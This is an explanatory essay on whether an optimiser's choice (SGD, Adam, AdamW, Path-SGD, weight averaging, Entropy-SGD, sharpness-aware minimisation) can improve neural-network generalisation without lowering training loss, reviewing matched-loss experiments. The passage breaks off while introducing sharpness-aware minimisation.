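# Can an optimiser improve generalisation without lowering training loss?

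## The question and the terms it needs

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its predictions fit a set of examples called the training set. A loss function scores each prediction, with lower scores for better ones. The optimiser is the rule that uses the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) to change the weights. Here the term also covers the rule's settings, which are step size, schedule, batch size and momentum. Engineers mostly choose optimisers for speed, but they want the finished model to predict well on examples outside the training set, which is called generalisation. The choice of optimiser may affect generalisation even when the training loss is the same.

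Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, gives a small example of this. The model is a product of two matrices, in effect a linear network with one hidden layer. Its task is to recover a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from far fewer measurements than the matrix has entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the measurements. Singh trained the model with each of nine optimisers, without any penalty, until the training loss fell below 10⁻⁷. Adam, long the default optimiser in deep learning, ended with a relative error of 0.570 against the hidden matrix. A variant of Adam that rescales all weights by one shared factor, instead of a separate factor for each weight, ended at 0.201. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at five step sizes spanning two orders of magnitude, so tuning does not explain its result.

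The same comparison on real data gave less consistent results. Singh hid parts of two hyperspectral images (pictures that record many wavelengths at each pixel) and used the model to fill in the hidden entries. When Singh chose step sizes using only the training data and matched training loss at 10⁻⁵, plain gradient descent had lower error than Adam on the hidden entries in every run. With the best step size for each method, the method with lower error varied from case to case.

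Can an optimiser improve generalisation without lowering training loss? Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues (2017) argued in *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* that it can, "even if actual optimization quality is not affected". This claim is often accompanied by a stronger one, that optimisation and generalisation in deep networks cannot be treated as separate problems. Both claims need their terms defined before evidence can test them.

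### Training loss, population loss and the gap

The training loss is the average loss on the examples used for training, leaving out any penalty terms. The population loss is the expected loss on new examples from the same source. Nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers estimate it on validation or test data that they kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two, which gives an identity:

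population loss = training loss + generalisation gap

Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the identity "tautological, yet important". The identity has also shaped how researchers divide up the field. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) uses it to sort research into work on optimisation, which studies why the training loss gets small, and work on generalisation, which studies why the gap stays small.

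For two optimisers A and B on the same problem, subtracting one identity from the other gives:

difference in population loss = difference in training loss + difference in gap

If A and B reach the same training loss, any difference in their loss on new data must therefore come from the gap. An optimiser with a higher training loss can still have a lower loss on new data if its gap is smaller by more than the difference in training loss. Suppose A reaches a training loss of 0.10 with a gap of 0.20, and B reaches 0.05 with a gap of 0.30. A's loss on new data is then 0.30, and B's is 0.35. This arithmetic does not explain why the gaps would differ.

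The gap between training and test error can change while the fit to the training data stays the same. Hardt and Recht describe an experiment on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, in which the labels are replaced with random ones. The same training procedure still drives the training loss to zero, but test error rises to 90 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. With the true labels, a network of about 1.6 million weights fitted all 50,000 training images perfectly under each of four recipes, which differed in whether they included randomly cropped images and a penalty on large weights. Test accuracy ranged from 85.75 to 89.31 per cent. These experiments vary the data and the penalty, so they leave open whether changing the optimiser alone can have the same effect.

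### The classical split of error

Learning theory had long divided a model's excess error into two parts when Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a third for the optimiser. Their account compares four predictors:

- f₀, the best predictor there could be;
- f₁, the best one that the chosen family of models contains;
- f₂, the member of the family with the lowest training loss;
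- f₃, the one the optimiser returns, having stopped within a tolerance ρ of that lowest training loss.

Writing L for population loss, averaged over random draws of the training set:

L(f₃) − L(f₀) = [L(f₁) − L(f₀)] + [L(f₂) − L(f₁)] + [L(f₃) − L(f₂)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which arises because the family of models is limited. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the sample is finite. The third is the optimisation error, which arises from stopping early. In the simplest bound that Bottou and Bousquet give, for models with d parameters and n examples, estimation and optimisation error together are at most a constant times ρ + √(d/n). The optimiser affects this bound only through ρ, the amount by which its training error exceeds the minimum. The bound holds for every predictor in the family at once, so it applies regardless of which rule found the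 predictor.

With enough computing time, ρ can become almost zero, and on this account the choice of optimiser then no longer affects generalisation. The choice matters a good deal when time runs out before the data do. Bottou and Bousquet found that stochastic gradient descent is among the worst methods for minimising training loss accurately but among the best for generalisation, because each step takes so little computation that the method can process more examples in the time allowed. So even in the classical account, an optimiser can generalise better while minimising training loss less accurately, but the gain comes from seeing more data.

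This analysis depends on Bottou and Bousquet's assumption, made "for simplicity", that f₂ is unique. The assumption is reasonable in their analysis of particular algorithms, where the loss is convex, shaped like a single bowl. It fails for a deep network with far more weights than examples. Neyshabur and colleagues note that such a network has many global minima of the training loss, and that for large networks the vast majority of them would overfit badly. The estimation error then has no definite value until f₂ is specified as one of these minima, and in practice the optimiser determines which one. The optimiser can therefore affect the estimation error even at ρ = 0, although the split confines its influence to ρ.

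### What the optimisers do

The rules below use the notation of *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). W is one weight matrix, G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and η is the step size. M is a running average of past gradients, updated by M ← βM + (1 − β)G, and V is the same kind of average of the gradient's squared entries.

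| Optimiser | Update | In words |
|---|---|---|
| SGD (stochastic gradient descent) | W ← W − ηG | Step downhill, with G computed on a small random batch of examples |
| SGD with momentum | W ← W − ηM | Step along the average of recent gradients |
| Adam | W ← W − η M̂ / (√V̂ + ε) | Divide each entry of the average by that entry's own typical size |
| Muon | W ← W − η UVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ | Keep the directions of the average and give them all equal strength |

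The hats on M̂ and V̂ mark a correction for the first few steps, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Gradient descent, unlike stochastic gradient descent, computes G on the whole training set. AdamW, a common version of Adam, also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For Muon, UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent directions and lists their strengths in Σ. Muon discards Σ, using a fast approximation because the exact decomposition would take too much compute at every step.

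Adam is fast because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which gives large steps to weights with small gradients. In Singh's matrix problem, the variant with one shared factor needed about eight times as many steps as Adam to fit the data. But gradient descent from small initial weights fits the strongest directions of the data first, and so tends towards low-rank solutions. Adam's division weakens that ordering, which was useful in this problem because the hidden matrix had low rank.

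Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is an optimiser's tendency to end at some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Explicit regularisation adds a preference to the objective as a penalty, for instance on the size of the weights.

Implicit regularisation can help most under interpolation, when the model fits the training data exactly and the training loss is zero or nearly so. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that on many tasks every network under consideration can do this, so nearly all further gains must come from closing the generalisation gap. In one-pass training, which is common in language-model pretraining, the optimiser sees each example only once. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains that SGD on fresh observations moves towards the best predictor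 on new data, whereas several passes over a finite sample can in principle overfit. One-pass training therefore leaves little or no gap to close, and an optimiser must improve generalisation in some other way.

Two more terms treat the loss as a landscape over the space of weights. A basin is a region from which descent leads to the same low area. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) describes recent work that divides training into a short early stage, when the weights jump between basins, and a much longer stage inside a single basin. If this is right, much of the choice between solutions happens early. Sharpness is how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from where training left them. A flat solution has low sharpness, though researchers disagree on how to measure sharpness and on whether flatness helps prediction.

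### When two training losses count as equal

A matched-loss comparison is between models that have the same training loss but were trained with different optimisers. Many experiments that look like this match the models on something other than training loss.

The most common substitute for training loss is accuracy. An influential experiment by Keskar and colleagues, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), reported high training accuracy for both small and large batches but different test accuracy. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, also found that smaller batches consistently gave lower test error, with a gap of 1.61 percentage points between small-batch and large-batch training. Equal accuracy does not imply equal loss, however. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, never reaches exactly zero, because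 a network that already classifies every example correctly can lower it further by becoming more confident. *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that small-batch runs generally reached lower training loss than large-batch runs, and warned that final training accuracy can mislead for this reason. Part of a small-batch advantage may therefore come simply from a better fit to the training data. Neyshabur and colleagues avoided this problem by modifying the loss so that it is exactly zero for any sufficiently confident correct answer.

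Penalties and noise also make "training loss" ambiguous. If the objective includes a penalty on the weights, two runs can reach the same objective value with different training losses. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and data augmentation, which alters the training images, both change the loss being optimised, so the logged loss is not the finished network's loss on the original examples. AdamW applies weight decay directly in the update, so the decay does not appear in any reported loss. Singh left out all explicit regularisation, which is much of the reason the matrix experiment is easy to interpret.

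The question also needs a rule for when to compare the optimisers. Ruan and colleagues use two. Their experiments give each optimiser the same training budget and tune its step size separately, while their theorems compare optimisers when each one's training loss first falls to a given threshold. Practitioners need the equal-budget comparison, but it mixes better fitting with better generalisation. Singh points out that comparing at the same step can also make a method that fits the data more slowly look deceptively good, because it has not yet had time to overfit. Comparing at a loss threshold avoids this problem, but the result can depend on the threshold chosen. For example, one of Ruan and colleagues' theorems guarantees Muon a larger margin (the lead of the right answer over its closest rival) than gradient descent at every matched loss except extremely small ones, where the guarantee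 no longer holds.

Chance also affects test performance. *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018) reports that networks with the same architecture, optimiser settings and training loss usually differ in test performance, presumably because random variation takes them to different minima. To compare networks, the paper used the saved snapshot of each one whose training loss was closest to 0.006. A difference between two optimisers has to be clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same optimiser.

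### Three meanings of "inseparable"

The claim that optimisation and generalisation are inseparable can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

**Underdetermination** means that two models can have the same training loss but different population losses. This is the weakest reading of the question, and a single well-matched pair of models is enough to establish it. The two models need not come from different optimisers, since random variation between runs of the same optimiser can produce the difference.

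Changing the optimiser to speed up training can have the **side effect** of changing the solution. Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart (2020), in *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?*, found that AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, generally reaches a different minimum from gradient descent. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, conclude that faster optimisation "is rarely a free lunch". "Rarely" is accurate because, in the limit of small steps, dividing the whole gradient by one shared factor changes the speed of gradient descent but not its path. A different solution also need not be better or worse. *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces* (2016) compared networks from different optimisers that had similar validation error, about 11 per cent. Two such networks can disagree on at most about 22 per cent of examples,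 and these disagreed on more than a third of that maximum.

**Irreplaceability** is the claim that no explicit penalty, combined with a neutral solver, can reproduce what the optimiser does. A neutral solver is an idealised method that minimises whatever objective it is given and adds no tendency of its own. If some penalty could do the optimiser's work, then even if both weaker readings were true, we could keep the old division of labour, in which a theorist writes the desired preference into the objective and an engineer minimises it by the fastest means available. For linear regression such a penalty exists, since a vanishingly small penalty on the squared size of the weights selects the same solution as gradient descent started from zero. For networks, however, *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) shows that no regularisation function accounts for gradient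 descent's behaviour, even for simple networks. Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, construct a convex problem in which no single regulariser, fixed without regard to the data distribution, accounts for how well SGD generalises. Neither result excludes a penalty that works well enough in practice, and irreplaceability remains the hardest of the three readings to establish.

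## Comparisons of optimisers on the same network

The simplest way to test whether the optimiser affects generalisation is to train one network several times, changing only the optimiser, and compare the results on new data. Early experiments suggested that SGD generalises better than Adam and similar optimisers. Later experiments found that better tuning removed much of the difference, and some recent ones found that Adam generalises better. Few of these experiments matched the training loss across optimisers, so most are weaker evidence on the question than their headline results suggest.

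### Path-SGD and the scale of the weights

Neyshabur and colleagues argued in 2017 that changing the optimiser can improve generalisation without improving optimisation, and gave Path-SGD as their example. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro designed it in *Path-SGD* (2015) for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights entering a ReLU by ten and dividing all the weights leaving it by ten does not change the network's predictions. An optimiser is rescaling-invariant if two networks that differ only in this way still compute the same function after each of its updates.

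SGD does not have this property. A path with only two weights, u and v, shows this. For an input of 1, the output is uv. Suppose that the loss falls by one unit for each unit that the output rises, and that the step size is 0.01. The gradient for each weight is then equal in size to the other weight. If u and v are both 1, SGD adds 0.01 to each, and the output rises from 1 to about 1.02. If u is 0.1 and v is 10, the output is also 1, but SGD adds 0.1 to u and only 0.001 to v, and the output rises to about 2.

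Path-SGD corrects for this by dividing each weight's gradient by a factor γ:

w ← w − (η/γ) ∂L/∂w

The factor γ for a weight is a sum over all the paths from input to output that run through it, where each path contributes the product of the squares of its other weights. In the example, γ is v² for u and u² for v. The unequal pair then moves to 0.101 and 10.1, whose product is 1.02, the same as for the equal pair. A large network has a huge number of paths, but computing all the factors takes only about as much computation as adding one example to each batch. The rule approximates steepest descent under a measure of distance that compares networks by the products of weights along their paths. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro expected this measure to act as implicit regularisation as well as speed up training.

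The experiments compared Path-SGD with SGD and AdaGrad on four datasets of small images, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units each. Without dropout and with ordinary starting weights, Path-SGD sometimes ended with considerably lower test error than the other two, and in some cases the advantage remained after training error had reached zero. SGD did slightly better on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10.

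These results fit the claim but are not a strict test of it. The objective was cross-entropy, and optimisers that all reach zero training error can still differ in training loss. The results are shown as learning curves, without final values, and the comparison leaves out Adam and SGD with momentum.

### SGD against the adaptive methods

AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam are adaptive methods, which give each weight its own step size based on that weight's past gradients. RMSProp is roughly Adam without the averaging of gradients. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues compared these three with SGD and SGD with momentum on four tasks in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017). They also constructed a linear problem in which adaptive methods fit the data but fail on new examples.

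They trained each network from five random starting points. They tried five step sizes, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and extended the grid whenever the best value lay at its edge. They also tuned how the step size shrank during training, but left Adam's other settings, including ε, at their defaults. When a task had a development set (held-out data for tuning), they chose the settings that reached the best score on it at any point in the run. CIFAR-10 had none, so they chose the settings with the lowest final training loss.

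Wilson and colleagues concluded that adaptive methods generalise worse even when they reach an equal or lower training loss. The strength of the evidence for this varies widely across their four tasks.

| Task | Fit to the training data | Result on held-out data | Value as matched-loss evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-10 images | Adaptive methods worse at the end | Test error 7.65% for SGD, 9.60% for RMSProp | None at the end of training |
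| Predicting the next character in *War and Peace* | Some RMSProp settings better than SGD | SGD best, with a test loss of 1.212; those RMSProp settings much worse | Some |
| Parsing sentences, discriminative model | Adam with default settings best | F1 score 91.24 for SGD, 91.11 for tuned Adam | Slight |
| Parsing sentences, generative model | Adam among the best | Adam worst | The most of the four |

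The CIFAR-10 result became the best known, although it is weak evidence about generalisation at equal loss. RMSProp, the best of the adaptive methods there, had a test error almost two percentage points above SGD's. But by epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), SGD and momentum also did better than every adaptive method on the training data, so the adaptive methods may have predicted worse because they fit worse. The middle of the run is more relevant because, from about epoch 50, SGD and momentum had lower test error while the adaptive methods still had lower training error.

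Generative parsing is a cleaner case because its score, perplexity, is the exponential of the average loss, so lower training perplexity means lower training loss. The model learns to predict sentences together with their grammatical structure. Adam had one of the best training curves of the five optimisers but the worst perplexity on the development set, so its generalisation gap must have been larger. Wilson and colleagues tuned settings by each run's best development score, so late overfitting did not count against a setting. However, the network used dropout, so the recorded training perplexity may differ from that of the finished network. The experiment also tested Adam at only one value of ε.

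### What wider tuning changed

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, started from the fact that some optimisers contain others as special cases. They say that one optimiser includes another if some choice of its settings reproduces the other's updates as closely as desired. SGD with momentum includes SGD, because setting the momentum to zero gives SGD. Adam includes SGD with momentum, but matches its updates closely only when ε is very large.

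Adam behaves almost like momentum when ε is large, because it divides the averaged gradient M̂ by √V̂ + ε. If the gradients of two weights have typical sizes of 0.001 and 0.1, then at the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ the divisors are almost exactly 0.001 and 0.1, so Adam boosts the first weight's step a hundredfold relative to the second's. At an ε of 100 the divisors are 100.001 and 100.1, which are nearly equal. Adam then moves every weight by about (η/100)M̂, which is a momentum step with a step size of η/100. The difference between the two methods disappears as ε grows, with η growing in proportion.

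Perfectly tuned Adam therefore cannot do worse than perfectly tuned momentum on the measure used for tuning. Choi and colleagues tested whether this holds with a realistic amount of tuning. They tuned six optimisers on four main tasks, three in image classification and one in language modelling, with 50 or 100 trials per optimiser on each task. A more general optimiser never did worse than its special cases, within the error bars, on validation or test data.

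"On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning" repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Wilson and colleagues. Tuning over the original grid reproduced the original ranking. Tuning momentum and ε as well brought all four optimisers to nearly the same test error. But the final search range for Adam's ε was 10⁶ to 10¹⁰, at least fourteen orders of magnitude above the default. With ε that large, Adam is practically momentum SGD, so this result does not show that Adam's separate scaling of each weight's step generalises well.

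A second experiment by Choi and colleagues is stronger evidence. They kept ε and the other settings at the values Wilson and colleagues had used, and tuned only the step size and its schedule, using a linear decay. Again, all the optimisers performed equally well within the error bars. The CIFAR-10 gap therefore depended on the schedule and is poor evidence that Adam's scaling leads to worse solutions. Choi and colleagues did not rerun the parsing tasks, so the parsing results still stand as the cleaner case, with their original limits on tuning.

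Choi and colleagues found the same ordering of optimisers for training error as for test error. Where a more general optimiser did better on test data, it had fitted the training data at least as well, so better fitting could explain the advantage. On the language-modelling task, Adam needed only 60 per cent as many steps as momentum to reach the target validation loss. These results do not show that the optimisers generalise equally at equal training loss. The inclusion argument concerns the best score each optimiser can reach, and tuning ε for validation error could improve that score by changing which solution Adam finds. The best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude across the four tasks, so the most useful amount of adaptivity varies between tasks.

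Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Generalization Gap of Adaptive Gradient Methods*, varied adaptivity more directly. Their optimiser, Padam, divides the averaged gradient by V̂ᵖ, where V̂ never decreases and the user chooses p between 0 and ½. At p = ½ it is Amsgrad, a close relative of Adam, and as p approaches 0 it becomes SGD with momentum. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, larger values of p gave faster early progress but worse test error later, while p = ⅛ did well on both measures.

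Their explanation is that strong adaptivity gives some weights very large steps, which forces the user to choose a small overall step size. After a few rounds of decay, the steps are too small to make progress. This agrees with the finding that a better schedule closes the gap. The explanation works less well for cases in which Adam fits the training data better but still predicts worse on new data, since an optimiser that stalls should also fit worse.

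### Weight decay under Adam

Some of Adam's disadvantage on images came from explicit regularisation that did not work as users expected. The usual penalty, L2 regularisation, adds a multiple of the squared size of the weights to the loss, which adds a term λw to each weight's gradient g. Under SGD the update becomes:

w ← w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

With plain gradient descent, an L2 penalty adds a term λw to the gradient, so each step shrinks every weight by the same proportion. This is weight decay, which is why software libraries used the two names interchangeably. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that the two differ under Adam. Adam divides the whole gradient, including the λw term, by its typical size, so weights with large gradients shrink proportionally less than others. Their version, AdamW, divides only the gradient of the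 loss and applies the shrinkage separately.

AdamW had about 15 per cent lower test error, in relative terms, than Adam with L2 regularisation. The improvement held on CIFAR-10 and a reduced-size version of ImageNet, for runs of 100 to 1,800 epochs and several learning-rate schedules. It made Adam competitive with SGD with momentum on image classification, where SGD with momentum had usually performed better.

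This weakens the case that Adam's implicit regularisation caused the gap in the earlier comparisons. Wilson and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with an L2 penalty, and the same L2 coefficient regularises differently under SGD and Adam. That difference cannot fully explain the gap, though, because Choi and colleagues closed it by tuning only the schedule, with the L2 coefficient unchanged.

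Theory suggests that better weight decay does not always remove the difference. *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (2021) compares Adam with gradient descent, both with weight decay, on a simplified model of image data. The two reach the same solution in convex problems, but Adam generalises worse in the neural network. The analysis attributes this to the non-convex loss and concludes that adding regularisation cannot correct it. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) finds that Adam works only with much less weight decay than AdamW can use. In its experiments with batches of 16, Adam's error rose sharply once the decay coefficient passed 0.05, while AdamW remained stable up to 0.5. The theorems cover a particular model of data, so they do not establish how much of the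 difference on real images comes from weight decay.

AdamW usually generalises better than Adam for convolutional networks on images, according to *Adam-family Methods with Decoupled Weight Decay in Deep Learning* (2023), but earlier studies found Adam better for LSTMs, a type of network for sequences such as text.

### Whether optimisers end in different local optima

A common explanation for any remaining difference is that optimisers end in different local optima, some of which generalise better than others. *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, by Im, Tao and Branson, tested whether optimisers do end in different optima. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network on handwritten digits with several optimisers, including SGD, momentum, RMSProp and Adam. Every optimiser started from the same weights and used the same batches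 and dropout choices. They then computed the loss at points between the trained networks' weights.

For every pair of optimisers, a region of high loss separated the two end points. Im, Tao and Branson also switched optimisers a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through training. Even a late switch, when training accuracy had almost stopped rising, led to a different end point. Within a few epochs, training accuracy reached the level typical of the new optimiser. After a switch from Adam to SGD, one network's weights moved back towards their starting values.

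The results gave less support to the second half of the explanation. SGD had the lowest training accuracy, slightly below that of Adam, RMSProp and a related method, which had the highest. Accuracy on the validation images did not differ between optimisers, even though the networks disagreed on many examples.

These end points may also lie in one connected low-loss region rather than in separate basins. As Im, Tao and Branson acknowledge, the plots cover only two-dimensional slices of a space with millions of dimensions. Loss can be high on the straight line between two points even if a low-loss path connects them elsewhere. Research on mode connectivity has found that curved paths of low loss often join separately trained networks.

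This would also help reconcile the late switches with the idea that training settles into one basin early, because a switched run could move a long way without leaving the basin. Connected minima are therefore evidence against the picture of minima as separate pits, but not against the finding that optimisers produce different functions. Measurements on new data are needed to show whether one of those functions predicts better.

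### Recent comparisons

Several comparisons from 2026 report both training and test results, and in some the optimiser with the higher training loss predicts better. In a small experiment in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026), Adam fitted the training data almost exactly but had a mean squared error of 0.220 on test data. SGD's error was about 0.064 in training and 0.060 on test data. However, the optimisers were not tuned to converge at similar rates. Adam might have predicted as well as SGD if it had stopped when its training error was 0.064.

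*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares SGD with L-BFGS, a method that estimates the curvature of the loss as well as using its gradient. L-BFGS can reach much lower training loss, but by then it has overfitted and generalises poorly. With early stopping, the two methods perform similarly on test data, although their solutions remain qualitatively different.

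In *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026), Adam reached the lowest training loss, but lower training loss did not always bring higher test accuracy. The runs lasted 100,000 steps without early stopping, which the paper names as a possible cause of overfitting. Without a comparison at equal training loss, results like these show only that lowering the training loss further can hurt generalisation.

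In language-model pretraining, validation losses under one optimiser can closely predict those under another. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares Adam with four newer optimisers (Adam-mini, Lion, Soap and Scion), using the same starting weights and the same stream of data. After 10,000 steps, a straight line relates the validation losses under Adam to those under each of the others with an R² of at least 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. One optimiser could still have lower losses than another throughout, because a straight-line relationship does not require the losses to be equal.

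Larger differences appear when the new data differ systematically from the training data. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) compared Adam and SGD on six datasets with spurious correlations, where some features usually accompany the right answer in training but do not determine it. In one dataset, each image shows a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle determines the label, but the digit is easier to learn and matches the label 95 per cent of the time.

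On this dataset the researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of digit and vehicle that a network classifies least accurately. SGD scored 0.81 per cent and Adam 14.17 per cent, so both relied heavily on the digit. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, on data in which the digit no longer helped predict the label. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.04 per cent for SGD and 84.66 per cent for Adam, which suggests that the earlier layers had learned more about the vehicles under Adam than under SGD. Adam also had better worst-group accuracy on two established image benchmarks and two established text benchmarks, after the researchers tuned step size, momentum and weight decay for each optimiser.

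Of the six comparisons, the one best suited to this question uses artificial data with 50 binary inputs. A complicated rule involving eight of the inputs always gives the label, and one other input is strongly correlated with the label. Vasudeva and colleagues compared the networks at the lowest training loss that both optimisers reached. Test accuracy was 97.87 per cent with Adam and 89.58 per cent with SGD, and a difference in how well the networks fitted the training data cannot explain this gap. The researchers do not report matched training loss for the other five datasets.

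Most of these tests also use test data chosen to break a pattern that held in training, so they measure something other than population loss as defined here. On a simpler artificial problem where the test data followed the training distribution, Adam's advantage was only about 0.3 percentage points at comparable training loss. Vasudeva and colleagues accept that SGD's tendency towards simple solutions may be better when new data resemble the training data. If so, the better optimiser depends on which features will remain reliable. Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should choose an optimiser partly for the kind of solution it favours, as they already do with architectures.

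## Methods built to generalise better at equal or higher training loss

SGD and Adam are general-purpose optimisers, and any effect they have on generalisation is a by-product. Researchers have also built methods to improve generalisation, and some of these produce models that predict new data better while fitting the training data slightly worse. Several of these methods make one change to an existing optimiser, so it is easier to identify what caused a gain than when comparing SGD with Adam.

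### Averaging the weights from one run

In ordinary training the step size shrinks towards zero, and the weights settle at one point. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, proposed keeping the step size fairly high near the end, so that the weights keep moving, and then averaging the points they pass through. The method is called stochastic weight averaging (SWA), and in most of the CIFAR experiments it ran as follows:

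1. Train the network with ordinary SGD for about three quarters of the usual number of epochs.
2. Continue with a constant step size. (A variant lowers the step size over a few epochs, then raises it again abruptly, and repeats the cycle.)
3. Save a copy of the weights, w, after each epoch, or at the end of each cycle.
4. Add the copy to the running average of the n copies so far: w_SWA ← (n·w_SWA + w)/(n + 1).
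5. After training, pass the data through the averaged network once to recompute the statistics for batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

SGD never uses the averaged weights, so averaging does not change the training run. It only requires storing one more copy of the weights and performing at most one averaging operation per epoch.

| Data and network | SGD | SWA, same number of epochs | SWA, extra epochs |
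|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.55% | 73.91% | 74.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 78.49% | 79.77% | 80.35% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 80.82% | 81.46% | 82.15% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.15% | – | 76.97% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.31% | – | 78.94% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 77.65% | – | 78.44% |

The figures are test accuracies. "Extra epochs" means 50% more epochs on CIFAR-100 and ten more on ImageNet. The middle column is the fairest comparison, because only SWA had the ten extra epochs on ImageNet.

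Izmailov and colleagues also found that, for ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the averaged network had a slightly higher training loss than the SGD network, but its test error was about 1.5 percentage points lower. They report that SWA's training loss is often slightly higher. The loss they plotted includes an L2 penalty, so it is not quite the training loss as defined here, but the penalty probably does not explain the difference. Averaging tends to lower the penalty, because the squared length of the averaged weights is never more than the average squared length of the copies. The result is fairly direct evidence that a network can predict better with a higher training loss.

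The averaged solution lies in the same basin as the SGD solution. Izmailov and colleagues found no barrier in the loss along the straight line between them. The SGD solution was near the edge of a wide, flat region, close to a steep rise, and the averaged solution was further inside. The test error had a similar shape to the loss but was slightly shifted.

A one-dimensional example shows why the shift between training and test loss matters. Suppose the training loss is flat between w = 0 and w = 1 and steep on either side, and the test loss has the same shape moved 0.1 to the left. A run that stops at w = 0.95 has the lowest possible training loss but is on the slope of the test loss. A run that stops at w = 0.5 has the same training loss and is on the flat part of both curves. An optimiser can therefore improve generalisation by stopping nearer the middle of the same basin.

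Another possible explanation is that SWA imitates an ensemble, a group of networks whose averaged predictions are usually more accurate than those of any one member. Write each saved copy as w_SWA + Δᵢ, and let f be the network's prediction for some input. For small Δᵢ,

f(w_SWA + Δᵢ) ≈ f(w_SWA) + ∇f(w_SWA)·Δᵢ

The Δᵢ add up to zero because w_SWA is the average of the copies, so the second term cancels when we average the predictions. The ensemble then differs from the averaged network only by terms of order Δ². In one test on CIFAR-100, the averaged network and the ensemble chose the same label for 95.26 per cent of images, while successive copies agreed on at most 87.33 per cent. SWA's advantage may therefore come from cancelling the errors of individual copies, and flatness may be a by-product.

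Averaging can also improve the fit to the training data. Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100 with a constant step size. The individual networks stayed at about 65 per cent accuracy, but the network with their averaged weights reached 81.7 per cent. Much of this gain probably comes from ordinary optimisation, since a constant step size keeps the weights jumping around a low-loss region and averaging removes the jumps. Only the comparison with SGD whose step size was fully decayed separates better generalisation from better fitting.

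### Entropy-SGD

Two years before SWA, Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, tried to steer training towards wide valleys directly. Instead of minimising the training loss L, their method maximises the local entropy:

F(w) = log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²) dw′

The integral is large when many points w′ near w have low loss, so it can be larger in a wide valley than in a deeper but narrower one. The setting γ determines how close to w the points must be to count. The integral can't be computed exactly for a large network, so each update includes a short inner run of SGD. Starting from w, the method takes 5 to 20 noisy steps, with a pull back towards w, and keeps a running average μ of the points visited. It then moves w towards μ.

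Entropy-SGD was designed to find solutions that generalise, but its results were the reverse of SWA's. Chaudhari and colleagues report that its training loss was always lower than SGD's, yet this brought no clear benefit on images. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 7.81 per cent, against 7.71 per cent for SGD, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. It did slightly better than the baselines on two text-prediction tasks.

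*Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) found that Entropy-SGD can overfit rapidly, as SGD can. A PAC-Bayes bound guarantees a limit on population loss by comparing what was learned with a "prior", a distribution over weights that must not depend on the training data. Entropy-SGD maximises local entropy, which amounts to tuning that prior on the training data and makes the guarantee invalid.

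### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the training loss at a point with the worst training loss in its neighbourhood. Apart from the usual L2 penalty, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) aims to solve:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

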